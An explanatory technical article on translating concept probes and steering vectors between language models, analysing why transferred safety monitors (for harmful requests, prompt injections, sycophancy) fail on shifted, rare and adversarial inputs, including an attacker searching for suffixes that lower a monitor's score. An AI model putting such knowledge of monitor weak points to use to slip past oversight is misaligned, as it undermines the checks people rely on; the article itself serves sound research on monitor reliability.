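# Stress-testing concept translations between neural networks on shifted, rare and adversarial inputs

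## What is a translation between two networks' concepts, and how can it fail?

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the vector from the layer before it, and the last produces an output, such as a label for an image or a probability for every possible next word. The vector at a chosen layer is the network's representation of the input. In a language model, this vector may have several thousand coordinates, and a concept often corresponds to a direction that combines many of them. For example, requests for help with a robbery lie further along a direction for harmfulness than requests for a recipe. Two networks that handle the same inputs equally well usually lay out their representations differently. A translation between their concepts is a function that maps a concept's direction in one network's space to the matching direction in the other's.

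Suppose a company runs a chat model, A, and screens incoming requests with a monitor that detects the concept "harmful request" in A's representations. The company then replaces A with a successor, B. The old monitor does not fit B, and the labelled examples used to train it may be unavailable because someone deleted them, privacy rules prevent moving them, or they belong to another vendor (Alpman and Altun, 2026). If the examples are still available, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* recommends training a new monitor on B, which takes little effort. If they aren't, translating the concept from A to B would let the company reuse the old monitor without new labels.

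### A concept as a direction

Let h_A(x) be A's representation of an input x, usually the vector at the last token (word or word fragment) of the text, and let h_B(x) be B's. A probe is a simple classifier on these vectors. A linear probe has a readout w, with one weight per coordinate, and gives each input the score wᵀh_A(x). It classifies inputs that score above a threshold as harmful. Probes are usually measured by their AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

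The easiest readout to compute is the mean difference, which is the average representation of the harmful examples minus the average representation of the harmless ones. Other methods also correct for how widely each class spreads along each direction. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured AUROCs for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models of 0.96 to 0.98 with the correction and 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference.

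Harmfulness seems easy to detect in a chat model's activations. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests in each of eight chat models. On held-out requests from the same collections, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at the request's last token. This shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the models use it.

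Steering tests how a network uses a concept. It adds a steering vector v to the representation, replacing h with h + a·v for some strength a, to push the network toward the concept. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that pushing along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along a separate refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. So "harmful request" and "request this model will refuse" are different concepts, and anyone translating one of them into network B should know which it is.

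The best probe is also not always the best steering vector. In Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness tests, the best probe direction moved the models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. A direction can detect a concept well by discounting distracting variation, but this doesn't help it steer the model.

All this assumes that concepts are directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, doubt that every feature is a direction or that every good model shares every feature. But they see considerable evidence for weaker versions of both claims, which are enough for translation.

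### The map

If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, the company might be able to apply the old readout to B unchanged. Cao and colleagues applied their probes without retraining to 138 fine-tuned versions of the same eight models, and at the request's last token the probes worked as well as before. Fine-tuning had left the coordinates the probes used roughly in place.

Separately trained models generally don't share a coordinate system, even when their representations are the same size. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved safety probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose representations both have 4,096 coordinates. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.639 in raw coordinates. The average rose to 0.843 when they represented each input in both models by its similarity to a common set of anchor inputs.

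The more common remedy is a translation map T, which turns A's representation of an input into an estimate of B's:

h_B(x) ≈ T(h_A(x)) = M h_A(x) + b

Here M is a matrix and b is a constant offset. Fitting them means running the same anchor inputs through both networks and choosing the M and b that best map each input's vector in one network to its vector in the other. The anchors need no concept labels. Alpman and Altun use 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and Sadeghi and Becker use 12,800 short texts from Wikipedia. The distribution the anchors are drawn from is called the fitting distribution, and in both cases it has little to do with harmful requests.

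Probes and steering vectors travel through such a map in different ways. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes forward: v becomes Mv, and the offset cancels. A readout has to score B's vectors as it once scored A's, which calls for a second map from B back to A, h_A(x) ≈ M′h_B(x) + b′. Substituting this into the old score gives

wᵀh_A(x) ≈ (M′ᵀw)ᵀh_B(x) + constant

so the translated readout is M′ᵀw. A toy case shows why the distinction matters. Let B's representation equal A's except that its first coordinate is ten times as large. The steering vector (1, 1) must become (10, 1) to have the same effect. The readout (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1), because the score has to undo the enlargement.

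### Fitting it

Ordinary least squares picks the M and b that minimise the total squared error over the anchors:

Σ ‖M h_A(x) + b − h_B(x)‖²

M can have more unknown entries than the anchors can determine. For two of Alpman and Altun's models, with 2,560 and 4,096 coordinates, M has about 10.5 million entries, but 600 anchors supply fewer than 2.5 million numbers to match. Infinitely many matrices therefore fit the anchors perfectly but translate other vectors differently.

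Ridge regression settles the matter by adding a penalty α‖M‖² on the size of the entries, with α chosen on held-out text. Among maps that fit about equally well it prefers the smallest. An orthogonal Procrustes map accepts a much stronger restriction. It may rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, so it minimises

Σ ‖R h_A(x) − h_B(x)‖² subject to RᵀR = I

after subtracting each network's average vector. The solution has a closed form: sum the products h_B(x)h_A(x)ᵀ over the anchors, take the singular value decomposition USVᵀ of the result, and set R = UVᵀ. Lengths and angles survive the trip, and probes and steering vectors now travel by the same matrix, since the reverse of a rotation is its transpose. With few anchors the guarantee is only partial. Six hundred centred vectors span at most 599 dimensions, and the map discards whatever part of a concept lies outside them.

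Anchors can be concept vectors instead of sentences. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes fitting a rotation on pairs of concept vectors from two models, then using it to transfer steering vectors between the models for concepts left out of the fit.

For any translation method, the natural baseline is a native probe, meaning one trained from scratch in B. Retention is the translated probe's above-chance performance as a share of the native probe's. Chance is an AUROC of 0.50, so if the native probe scores 0.90 and the translated probe 0.80, retention is 0.30/0.40, or 75 percent.

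### Stitching

A translation map can also join two networks into one. Stitching runs an input through the first layers of A, applies T, and feeds the result to the remaining layers of B, with both networks frozen. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, set out two ways to train T. Direct matching minimises the distance to B's own representation:

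E ‖T(h_A(x)) − h_B(x)‖

Task-loss matching ignores that distance and minimises the error of the stitched network's final answer, where B_top stands for B's remaining layers, y for the correct answer and L for the loss:

E L(B_top(T(h_A(x))), y)

Unlike direct matching, task-loss matching requires labels. A translation trained this way can send B_top any vector that produces the right answer, including vectors B would never compute itself.

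Direct matching can also fail, because a small error at the join can grow in later layers. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large vision models and reduced the mismatch at the join to the order of a thousandth, but found much larger gaps in the final features, especially when they joined the models at an early layer. They got better results by training the map to match B's final features instead.

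The technique began as a way to compare networks. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another and called the results "Franken-CNNs". With no map in between, the error exceeded 99 percent. A trained stitching layer after the first convolutional layer reduced it to 43 percent, the same as the intact network's. With the stitching layer after the fifth convolutional layer, the error was 50 percent if both networks had trained on the same images and 65 percent if the network supplying the early layers had trained on photographs of places. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the extra error into a measure, the stitching penalty, and used it to argue for an "Anna Karenina" scenario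 in which all successful networks end up with similar representations. They interpret a low penalty to mean that a linear map can match the representations in the subspace that matters for the task, but other concepts may lie outside that subspace.

Language models can also be stitched together, within limits. Chen and colleagues joined GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and measured a next-word prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better). Medium alone scores 2.77 and small alone 3.07, so the hybrid performed about as well as the smaller model.

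### Inputs that put a translation to the test

The translated monitor and B's own probe may agree on thousands of ordinary requests but disagree on other inputs, called disagreement inputs. Three kinds of test input are likely to include them, and each needs a different kind of search.

Shifted inputs come from a different domain than the anchors or the concept's training examples. A monitor trained on English questions typed by users may later be applied to source code, Turkish text or a four-thousand-token document with an instruction buried in it. These inputs are easy to collect once someone has thought of the domain. The probe's examples and the map's anchors usually come from different sources, so there are two distributions to track, and an input can be shifted relative to only one of them.

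Rare inputs, such as a chat request about culturing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, belong to the expected domain but seldom appear in it. Failures on them barely change average scores. If a translated probe ranks one in a hundred harmful requests below every harmless request, its AUROC falls by at most 0.01.

An adversarial input is one that somebody chose because it causes a failure. Alpman and Altun, for instance, allowed an attacker 20 queries to find a suffix that lowers the monitor's score. An input's frequency in ordinary traffic doesn't measure this risk, because the attacker decides how often the input appears.

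The same gap matters for goals. A goal such as "do not assist with harmful requests", stated in A's concepts, applies to every input that A's concept of a harmful request covers, including inputs nobody has run through either network. If the translated concept matches the original only on the fitting distribution, B can acquire a goal that has the same name but applies to different cases outside that distribution.

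### Why the verdicts differ

A disagreement by itself does not say what went wrong. There are three possible causes, and each has a comparison that exposes it.

The source concept may already be wrong on an input before any translation. Running the original probe on A's representations of the same inputs tests for this. Cao and colleagues did so with requests from collections that were not used to train their probes. The near-perfect AUROC dropped to between 0.83 and 0.96 against ordinary harmless requests, and to between 0.67 and 0.93 against harmless requests written to look harmful. At its original threshold, the probe at the request's last token flagged only 27 to 51 percent of the new harmful requests. It had evidently learned, in part, the style of its training sources, and even a perfect map would have carried that fault over to B.

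Alternatively, the probe is sound but the map translates it incorrectly. Refitting the map on anchors from the new domain, with the test inputs held out, should then restore performance. Alpman and Altun trained probes on one collection of prompt injections (texts that try to override a model's instructions) and tested them on another. The translated mean-difference probes had a median AUROC of 0.781 with SQuAD anchors and 0.914 with unlabelled anchors from the second collection, compared with 0.889 for native probes. The lead over native probes is probably noise, since the test set had only 116 prompts, but refitting seems to have fully corrected the translation. The same six models served as sources and receivers, so the source probes also scored roughly 0.889 in their own models, and the shortfall from 1 is due to the probes.

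The remaining possibility is that the two networks represent the input so differently that no map of the chosen class can align them. A refitted map then still fails, and a probe trained natively in B is needed to test whether B represents the concept at all. Cao and colleagues found a mixed case at the last token before the model starts its answer. In fine-tuned models that had become more likely to comply with harmful requests, the frozen probe kept a median of 38 percent of its original separation between the classes (the distance between their average scores, relative to the spread). A probe refitted in each new model kept 67 percent. The difference is information that had moved. No linear map can recover the missing third, because a linear probe with full access to B does not recover it either.

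Sometimes a concept covers different inputs in the two networks. Alpman and Altun tested a probe for sycophancy, where the label records whether a given model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. On one shared set of prompts, the models' labels matched only 70 percent of the time. Without any translation, the source probe scored 0.913 against its own model's labels and 0.800 against the receiving model's. After translation, it scored 0.798. Nearly all of the loss came from the difference in labels, so a better rotation would have gained almost nothing.

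| Source probe in A | Translated probe, map refitted | Native probe in B | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Good | The source concept was already wrong |
| Good | Good | Good | The original map was at fault |
| Good | Poor | Good | B has the concept, but this class of map cannot line the two up |
| Good | Poor | Poor | B does not carry the concept in a form the probe can read |

Real cases mix these rows, and two of the comparisons can mislead. A refitted map may fail only because it had too few anchors. In Alpman and Altun's tests, maps fitted on 600 anchors fell 10 to 30 percent short of the attainable agreement between translated and native directions. The native probe needs labels from the new domain, which the company in the example lacks. If the company trains that probe on its old kind of data instead, the native probe may be the one that is wrong.

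## Why can a map fitted on some inputs go wrong on others?

In Alpman and Altun's tests, new anchors repaired the translated prompt-injection probes, so the map fitted on SQuAD must have been wrong on those inputs. This can happen even when a single matrix relates the two networks exactly on every input.

### The error formula

Suppose that h_B(x) = M h_A(x) for every input x. From here on, M is the true matrix and T is the estimate that someone fits on the anchors. (An offset fits the same notation if h_A gets an extra coordinate that always equals 1.) On an input with representation h, the translation misses by (T − M)h. The average squared miss over a distribution Q of inputs is

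E_Q ‖(T − M)h‖² = tr((T − M) Σ_Q (T − M)ᵀ), with Σ_Q = E_Q[hhᵀ]

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The identity holds because the squared length of any vector v is the trace of vvᵀ. Σ_Q is the second-moment matrix of A's representations under Q: it records how large they are along each direction and how the directions vary together. The formula is easier to read along the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of Σ_Q. If q_i is the average squared size of the representations along u_i, then

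error = Σ_i q_i ‖(T − M)u_i‖²

Each term multiplies the map's error along a direction by how much Q varies along that direction. Fitting keeps the sum small only for the fitting distribution P. T can be badly wrong along a direction in which the anchors hardly vary, because that error adds little to the sum under P. If Q varies a lot along that direction, the same error makes the sum under Q large.

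Shifted, rare and adversarial inputs all fit this formula. A shift changes many of the weights q_i at once. Rare inputs carry little weight in the average, however large their error is. For an adversarial input, Q is a single vector h, and the attacker looks for an h that points in the direction where T − M is largest.

### Two features

Let both networks encode a common feature with variance 1 and a rare one with variance 0.01, both with mean zero and uncorrelated. The networks are identical, so the true map is the identity and both slopes should be 1. Fit T by ridge regression with a penalty of 0.04 on the average squared error. (With 600 anchors and a summed error, the equivalent penalty is 24.)

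Ridge regression shrinks each component by a factor that depends on its variance, as *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) derives from the singular value decomposition. When the loss averages the squared errors, the factor is variance/(variance + penalty). With a penalty of 0.04, the common feature, whose variance is 1, gets a slope of 1/1.04 = 0.96, and the rare one, whose variance is 0.01, gets 0.01/0.05 = 0.20. If the rare feature's variance then rises to 1 and the map isn't refitted, its slope stays at 0.20.

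| | Anchors | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the rare feature | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total variance | 1.01 | 2 |
| Squared error, common feature | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Squared error, rare feature | 0.0064 | 0.64 |
| Variance explained | 99.2% | 68% |

The map explains 36 percent of the rare feature's own variance in both columns, so it did not get worse. The rare feature's share of the total variance changed instead, from 1 percent among the anchors to half now.

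The same shrinkage changes which inputs a probe flags. Suppose a probe in A flags an input when the two features add up to more than zero, so its readout is (1, 1). Because the networks are identical, the map from B back to A has the same slopes, and the translated readout is (0.96, 0.20). An input with a common feature of −1 and a rare feature of 2 scores 1 on the original probe and −0.56 on the translated one, so it is a disagreement input. If both features follow normal distributions, the two probes disagree on 2.5 percent of inputs like the anchors and on 18.5 percent of the shifted ones.

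This is hard to detect with held-out anchors. Correcting the rare slope completely would raise the explained variance on those anchors from 99.2 to 99.9 percent, a difference that is easy to ignore or lose in noise.

### Why a better penalty only partly helps

In this noise-free example the best penalty is zero. Real representations don't match exactly, though, and without a penalty the mismatch gets into the slopes. For ordinary least squares with n anchors, more anchors than coordinates and noise of variance σ², the expected error per output coordinate is roughly

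σ² tr(Σ_P⁻¹ Σ_Q)/n

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites this as the sharp rate for the classical case. For the two features above, the rate is 2σ²/n on inputs like the anchors and 101σ²/n on the shifted ones. So dropping the penalty removes the systematic shrinkage but leaves the error from noise about fifty times as large on the shifted inputs as on inputs like the anchors.

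Tang and colleagues study maps with more coordinates than examples, as is usual in language models. They divide the directions of the training data into a few major ones with high variance and many minor ones with low variance. In one case they construct, the minor directions have little variance in training but a variance of 1 at test time. The error of ridge regression then falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, whatever the penalty. If the test data stay within the major directions, the error can fall like 1/n. At the slower rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples instead of ten.

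Principal component regression instead fits only along the major directions and sets every other slope to zero. It regains the faster rate in the constructed case, but only because the true relation there lies in the major directions. For a translation, that would mean B does not use the rare feature. If B does use it, a slope of zero is worse than ridge's 0.20.

Their results are more encouraging about mild shifts. If the training data have enough minor directions, ridge keeps its ordinary rate as long as the shift within the major directions is bounded and the minor components are not much larger overall at test time than in training. How the test data spread variance among the minor directions doesn't matter. A company could check the size of those components by running new, unlabeled inputs through A alone.

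The best penalty also depends on the test distribution. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that under shift it can even be negative, which enlarges slopes instead of shrinking them. People usually choose the penalty on held-out text from the fitting distribution, so when the inputs shift, they have tuned it for the wrong distribution.

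How much this matters for language models depends on where their representations differ. Alpman and Altun found that models align better along high-variance directions than along low-variance ones in all 120 combinations of model pair and dataset they tested. The models therefore have least in common along the low-variance directions, which are also the ones that anchors measure worst.

### Directions the anchors leave open

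Suppose the rare feature has the same value r₀ in every anchor. A map that gives it a slope of s and an offset of (1 − s)r₀ outputs s·r₀ + (1 − s)r₀ = r₀, which is correct for every anchor whatever s is, so slopes of 1, 0 and −50 all fit the anchors perfectly. On a new input where the feature has the value r, the output is off by (s − 1)(r − r₀).

The anchors also don't determine the slope from A's rare feature to B's common feature, so a map that translates the common feature perfectly on the anchors can corrupt it on other inputs. In general, if the anchors don't vary along a direction u, then for any vector a, T + auᵀ with a suitable offset fits them exactly as well as T.

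A fitting method still has to return one answer. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that ridge regression always has a unique solution, and here that solution has a slope of 0 for any positive penalty. With no penalty, the common choice is the smallest matrix that fits, which also gives a slope of 0. The translation then always sets B's rare feature to r₀ because of the fitting method, not because of any evidence about B.

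A Procrustes map that must be a full rotation or reflection can't do this, because it preserves lengths. With two features, its slope must be 1 or −1, and both values fit the anchors equally well. If the fit returns −1, a concept that depends only on the rare feature is reversed.

Adding anchors from the same source improves the map along directions that vary a little in that source, but not along directions that don't vary at all. If some feature of A responds only to source code, a million more Wikipedia sentences won't determine the map's slope along that feature, whereas a single anchor containing code would if there were no noise. A set of 600 centred anchors leaves the map undetermined in at least 3,497 of 4,096 dimensions. Errors are harmless in any dimensions that neither network uses, and there may be some, but we can't identify them from the anchors.

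### When one matrix is not enough

So far M has been the same everywhere. Suppose instead that a single coordinate a in A corresponds to a² in B, and that the anchors' values of a are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line through them is a − 1/6, which explains 94 percent of the variance. But the line gives 2.8 at a = 3, where the value in B is 9, and −1.2 at a = −1, where the value in B is 1.

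Anchors between −1 and 0 would give the opposite slope, −1. Pooling the two sets gives a slope of 0, so the map explains none of the variation in either region. Refitting can therefore repair a translation in a new domain but ruin it in the old one, and a single map fitted on varied anchors may do worse in each domain than a map fitted on that domain alone.

Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes, from what Patil and colleagues call regression shift, where the relation between input and output changes. In the parabola example, B's relation to A stays the same, but the best linear slope still depends on the distribution of inputs, so covariate shift alone makes the old slope wrong. Unlike the errors in the two-feature example, this one remains even with unlimited anchors from the fitting distribution and no penalty. A more flexible map could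 follow the curve, but only over the range that the anchors cover.

Some evidence suggests that relations between language models vary by region. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports that concepts in Qwen and Llama models show limited and locally structured alignment, while successive training stages of a model are highly aligned. It is therefore safer to assume that a single matrix can translate between a model and its fine-tuned successor than between models from different developers.

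### What a general bound can promise

Learning theory has a standard result on classifiers that move to a new domain, which doesn't assume any linear relation between networks. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove it for yes-or-no classifiers. Let err_P(c) be the share of inputs from P on which a classifier c gives the wrong verdict. For a translated probe, the correct verdict can be that of B's own probe, so that the error is the rate of disagreement inputs. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

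err_Q(c) ≤ err_P(c) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The divergence d(P, Q) is based on how often two classifiers from the chosen class, such as all linear probes, disagree with each other. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs, between the disagreement rate under P and the rate under Q. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of err_P + err_Q that any single classifier in the class can reach.

The proof compares c with that best joint classifier, c*. Under Q, the error rate of c is at most its rate of disagreement with c* plus the error rate of c*. The disagreement rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher under Q than under P. Under P, it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

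The divergence can be estimated without labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a divergence of this type by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The more easily it succeeds, the further apart they are. They also don't assume that the correct labelling rule is the same in both domains. But λ has to be small, and this can't be checked from unlabelled inputs. In the parabola example, suppose B's verdict is whether a² is above 0.25. The correct rule is a > 0.5 between 0 and 1, and a < −0.5 between −1 and 0. No single threshold is correct on both intervals, and λ is 0.5.

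The bound can be very loose even when λ is zero. In the two-feature example, the original readout is correct under both distributions, so λ = 0, and the translated probe's error on the anchors is 0.025. But the class of linear probes also includes "rare feature above 0.2" and "rare feature above −0.2". These probes disagree on 95 percent of the anchors and 16 percent of the shifted inputs, so ½ d(P, Q) is at least 0.79. The bound therefore allows disagreement on over 80 percent of shifted inputs, but the actual rate is 18.5 percent. It is this loose because it has to cover the worst pair of probes in the class, even if that pair has nothing to do with the concept.

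The sampling term is also large in high dimensions. For linear probes on 4,096 coordinates, bringing it below 0.1 takes hundreds of millions of unlabelled inputs from each domain. The theorem limits only the average error under a fixed Q that someone can sample from, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for a single bad input after seeing the probe.

### When a linear relation must exist

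Everything above either assumed a linear relation between A and B or did without one. Identifiability theory studies when training has to produce one. The basic theorem, from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, covers networks that turn their final representation h(x) into probabilities by comparing it with one output vector g(y) for each possible answer y:

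p(y | x) = exp(h(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(h(x)ᵀg(y′))

Most language models have this form, with the next token as y. Suppose that A and B both have m coordinates and meet two conditions:

1. They assign identical probabilities to every answer on every input.
2. The answers are diverse enough. There are at least m + 1 of them, and among the differences between their output vectors are m that are linearly independent in both networks.

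Then h_B(x) = M h_A(x) for every input, with one invertible matrix M.

The proof is short. In each network, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of answers y and y₀ is (g(y) − g(y₀))ᵀh(x). The probabilities are identical, so this number is the same in A and B. Collect m independent differences as the columns of matrices G_A and G_B. Then G_Aᵀh_A(x) = G_Bᵀh_B(x), and therefore

M = (G_Bᵀ)⁻¹ G_Aᵀ

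This matrix depends only on the output vectors, so finding it requires no anchors, and it can't go wrong on unusual inputs as long as A and B still give identical outputs there. But identical outputs on every input is a strong condition, and Roeder and colleagues' equation holds only for inputs that have positive probability under the data distribution. If A and B match on all English text, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the matrix works on source code.

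Diversity is easy to satisfy in language models because their vocabularies usually far exceed the number of coordinates, but it fails in many image classifiers. A network with 10 classes and 512 coordinates has at most 9 independent differences, so identical outputs leave at least 503 dimensions of the representation undetermined.

The theorem also applies only to the last representation, while monitors often read earlier layers. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends an approximate version of it to earlier layers. If training determines the outputs uniquely, then the intermediate representations of two perfectly trained copies of a model match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²), where L measures how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances. The error is zero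 if those layers preserve distances exactly, but the square root grows quickly, reaching 0.14 for a distortion of 1 percent and 0.46 for 10 percent. Nelson and colleagues concede that the condition on the later layers is hard to test. Like the older theorem, their guarantee also covers almost every input under the data distribution but none outside it.

### Networks that are only close

Separately trained networks never have identical outputs. Whether nearly identical outputs imply a nearly linear relation depends on what "nearly" means.

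The usual measure of the difference between two networks' outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log loss from using one network's probabilities in place of the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, 2026) build on a theorem that four of them proved in 2025. It shows that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no invertible linear map brings their representations close together. This can happen because KL divergence gives almost no weight to tokens that are very unlikely under both models. If A gives a token a probability of e⁻²⁰ and B gives it e⁻³⁰, this adds only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the divergence. But the token's logit, the score h(x)ᵀg(y) that the network computes before converting scores to probabilities, differs by 10. Differences of this size over many unlikely tokens can rearrange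 the representation with no visible effect on the outputs.

The 2026 paper therefore measures closeness by the logits themselves:

d_logit² = E_P ‖logits of A − logits of B‖²

A small logit distance does guarantee a nearly linear relation between the two sets of representations. Their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when they are exact linear transformations of each other, is at least 1 − d_logit²/(m·μ). Here μ is the variance of one model's logits along the least variable of the m directions they occupy. This guarantee too is weaker when the logits hardly vary in some direction, because even a small distance then permits a large mismatch there.

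KL divergence bounds the logit distance only if every answer has at least some minimum probability τ, and the bound includes a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.01, which most people would call small, therefore guarantees almost nothing about the logit distance.

Nielsen and colleagues tested this by training student networks to imitate a teacher network. The teacher had learned to classify generated pictures of birds into 33 classes and to represent a visual attribute with 33 possible values, such as crest colour. The students were trained to match only the teacher's outputs for the classes. All networks used 10-coordinate representations.

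| | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Students trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Students trained on squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give 0.03. So the KL-trained students classified birds slightly better than their teacher but kept almost none of the attribute information that a linear probe can read from the teacher. No linear translation of the teacher's attribute probe could work on the students, because even a probe trained directly on them failed.

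Part of the gap may be due to better optimisation, because on the bird pictures the logit-trained students also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. On ordinary photographs in 100 classes, the gap in canonical correlation was smaller, 0.52 against 0.76. The networks were small, and the experiment has yet to be repeated on language models.

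The theorem shows that networks can be close in KL divergence and still have dissimilar representations. It doesn't show that this usually happens when networks are trained separately. Researchers observe approximately linear relations between networks trained with the standard loss, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the dynamics of early training may help produce them. In the synthetic experiments of the 2025 paper, wider networks had more similar representations and learned distributions that were closer under a more suitable distance.

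If a company replaces chat model A with B, similar average scores are weak evidence that a concept will translate. Both models may refuse a robbery request almost every time while their logits for a compliant first word differ enormously. An average can also hide large differences on rare inputs. If the models differ by 5 units of KL divergence on one request in a million and match on the rest, the average divergence is 0.000005. Comparing logits instead of probabilities would reveal the differences on unlikely words, but the logit distance is still an average over the input distribution P. To learn how the models compare on source code or attack prompts, the company has to run both models on those inputs.

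## Can stitching succeed by feeding the receiving network abnormal states?

So far the errors have appeared on inputs that differ from the anchors. A stitched network can also go wrong on ordinary inputs, because the map may turn them into abnormal states, meaning vectors the receiving network never computes for real inputs. B's later layers learned to process the vectors that B's earlier layers produce, and training didn't constrain how they respond to other vectors. Task-loss matching can therefore produce a map that uses those responses to get the right answers without matching A's concepts to B's.

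### Why a linear map is enough

Suppose the receiving network has two coordinates at the join, b₁ and b₂. On real photographs, b₁ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and b₂ is always 0. The later layers compute the score b₁ + 5b₂ and output "cat" if it is positive. The weight of 5 makes no difference on real photographs, so training did not correct it.

If we stitch this network to itself, the identity map is a perfect translation and classifies every photograph correctly, with a score of 1 for the correct class. The standard loss for such a classifier is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score for the correct class, so the identity map still has a loss of 0.31. A map that also copies the first coordinate into the second sends cats to (1, 1) and dogs to (−1, −1). This raises the score to 6 and lowers the loss to 0.0025. Accuracy stays at 100 percent, but no photograph would produce any of the translated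 vectors in the original network.

Real stitching layers have much more freedom. In ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer with 192 coordinates per image patch, the stitching layer has 37,056 adjustable parameters, and a ten-class task has only ten output scores per image to check.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that minimising the stitching layer's usual classification loss is formally equivalent to minimising a conditional information. This is the information about the task's labels that a restricted family of predictors can extract from B's representation beyond what it can already extract from A's. A successful stitch therefore shows only that A supplies enough information to predict those labels.

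The problem is worst for a translated monitor. The old probe reads B through a map M′ from B back to A, so its readout in B is M′ᵀw. Suppose the company has some labels for B and tunes M′ until the old probe classifies well. For any readout r in B, the matrix M′ = w rᵀ/‖w‖² gives M′ᵀw = r. Tuning M′ can therefore produce any linear probe on B, including probes unrelated to A's concept, so the company has trained a new probe instead of translating the old one.

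### Layers that fail to match themselves

*Model Stitching* (2022) had already reported unexpectedly high accuracy from stitching small ResNets, a common type of image classifier. Balogh and Jelasity looked for the reason. They trained ten ResNet-18s (eight blocks of layers each) and ten ViT-Tis (twelve blocks each) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks of the same type differed only in their random starting weights.

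They then joined every block to every other block, both within a network and between networks of the same type. Each layer should be most similar to itself within a network, and to the layer at the same depth in another network. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

| | Within a network, ResNet-18 | Within a network, ViT-Ti | Between networks, ResNet-18 | Between networks, ViT-Ti |
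|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, judged by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching picked the layer itself for only 51 of 80 ResNet layers and 29 of 120 transformer layers. Each of these maps started from a direct-matching solution, so training on labels must have caused the failures. But between transformers, direct matching's accuracy score identified the corresponding layer barely more often than chance.

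To check whether the translated vectors were abnormal, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer. The detector is itself a full-sized classifier, which first learns to predict an image's class from the layer's real activations. Its energy for a vector is

energy = −log Σ_j exp(logit_j)

which is low when at least one class gets a high score. Fine-tuning then pushes the energy below −25 for real activations and above −7 for activations that the same network computes on a large set of unrelated images. The detector never trains on stitched vectors, so it can't succeed by memorising quirks of a particular map.

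With task-loss matching, the stitched networks mostly kept excellent accuracy, but in most cases the detector could completely separate translated vectors from real ones. The exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some layers received abnormal vectors even when joined to themselves by a map that started as the identity, as in the cat and dog example. With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the vectors were normal.

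ResNet blocks differ in the width and height of their feature maps, so stitching between them requires resizing. Balogh and Jelasity ruled out this resizing as the cause of the abnormal vectors by finding the same pattern in a ResNet whose blocks all have the same size. Their detector results cover only small image classifiers on CIFAR-10.

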